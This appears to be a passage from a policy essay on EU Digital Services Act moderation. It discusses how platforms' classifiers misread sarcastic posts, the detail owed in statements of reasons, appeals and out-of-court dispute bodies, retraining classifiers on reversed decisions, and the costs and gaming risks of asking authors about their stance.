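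An out-of-court body in the EU can handle disputes about several platforms and from many more users than the Oversight Board, but it cannot force a company to restore a post or explain why its software failed. The Board can ask Meta detailed questions about its systems, as it did over the cartoon, and its satire decisions have also led to recommendations on how moderators should work. However, the chance that the Board will select an individual user's case is too small to rely on.

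A grant from the trust that administers the Board helped establish Appeals Centre Europe, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. Meta created and funded the Board. The Act requires certified bodies to be independent of platforms, including financially, and the centre's frequent rulings against Meta show no sign of favouritism.

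### Telling users how the software read them

A statement of reasons could include the stance that the platform attributed to the author. If the notice about the juicer joke said "Our software classified your post as supporting the claim that carrot juice cures cancer", the author could reply that the post was mocking the claim. A notice that said only "Your post broke our rules on health misinformation" would not show the author what the software got wrong. Article 17 arguably supports the more detailed notice already, because it requires reasons that are "as precise and specific as reasonably possible".

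Authors also need a way to supply missing context. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users who appeal against a removal or demotion will get a text box and can attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*, 2026). The person who posted the joke could attach a screenshot of the post it answered. This should help with sarcasm, which often depends on the conversation. But Ströbele Romero (*Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, 2026) describes the improvements as superficial and points out that unjustified account suspensions remain a problem.

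Meta will ask for this context only after it has acted. A platform could ask earlier. Before adding a warning to the post or removing it, the platform could tell the author how it interpreted the post and allow a few hours for a reply. The Act requires platforms to warn users before suspending them for frequently posting clearly illegal material, but not before removing a single post.

Some evidence suggests that platforms change decisions when the author's explanation prompts them to look again. User Rights passes that explanation to the platform at the start of a dispute. Eder and colleagues report that platforms then corrected their own decisions in 35.8% of completed cases, though the share ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. Some platforms may have reversed decisions to end the dispute quickly, so the figure does not measure how much the explanations helped.

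### Using reversals to correct the classifier

Eder and colleagues also suggest that platforms look for patterns in out-of-court decisions and use them to clarify rules, adjust the thresholds of automated systems and train moderators. Platforms could use successful internal appeals in the same way and add the restored posts to a classifier's training data.

Reviewers would have to record why the platform restored a post before the reversal could be used as a stance label. The post may have rejected the claim or taken no position, or the rule may not have applied. For the juicer joke, reviewers should enter "against" and note the sarcasm. Default decisions should stay out of the data, since nobody has judged those posts.

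Appealed posts are also a poor basis for setting thresholds. A platform that treated the 76% reversal rate in the earlier table as its error rate would overestimate its wrong flags and might raise the threshold too far. If it used the 26% rate, it would underestimate them. Appeals are better for finding the kinds of posts the classifier misclassifies, while random audits are better for measuring how often it does so. A platform can retrain the model on posts from both and test it on posts from neither source.

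### Cost, delay and gaming

Reviewing appeals carefully takes a lot of labor at this scale. If reviewers spent five minutes on each of the 45.3 million complaints that Maynard counted, the work would take about 3.8 million hours, which would occupy roughly 4,200 full-time reviewers for six months. At 30 seconds per complaint, about 420 reviewers would be enough, but they would have little time to read a conversation and open three attachments.

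Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) note in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that all eleven certified dispute bodies are currently free for users and that platforms pay the fees even when they win. They argue that the fees reward the number of cases a body handles rather than the quality of its decisions, and call for research before this flaw does lasting damage. Charging users would reduce weak complaints but would also discourage people with good ones, especially when the dispute is over a single post.

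Articles 20 and 21 do not require a platform to restore a post while its author waits for a decision on an appeal. If the post was a joke answering a rumour, few people will still be discussing that rumour after 65 days, the average wait at Appeals Centre Europe. A successful appeal may remove a penalty from the author's account, but readers who needed the correction will already have missed it.

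People who spread false claims can also exploit these protections. If notices reveal the stance label, posters can reword a post until the label changes, and they can pretend they were being sarcastic if that works on appeal. Article 23 requires platforms to suspend processing complaints from people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" ones. Under the Act, that term covers only complaints that a layperson could see are unfounded without real analysis, which will seldom be true of a false claim of sarcasm.

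Whether the harm from false replies outweighs the benefit of asking authors about their stance depends on the mix of posts. Suppose the platform asks every flagged author before it acts and accepts any answer that rejects the false claim. Suppose also that half of the wrongly flagged authors reply truthfully, and 20% of those who endorsed the claim lie. As before, a wrong flag does four times as much harm as a miss.

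| | 10% of posts endorse the claim | 80% of posts endorse the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags prevented | 4,500 | 1,000 |
| Endorsements that escape a flag | 1,840 | 14,720 |
| Harm prevented | 18,000 | 4,000 |
| Harm added | 1,840 | 14,720 |

When most posts reject or merely discuss the claim, asking authors what they meant before flagging their posts prevents far more harm than it causes, and it avoids more than ten times as many wrong flags as appeals would correct. Accepting every author's answer does more harm than good when most posts endorse the claim, so the platform would need a person to check the answers against the conversation.
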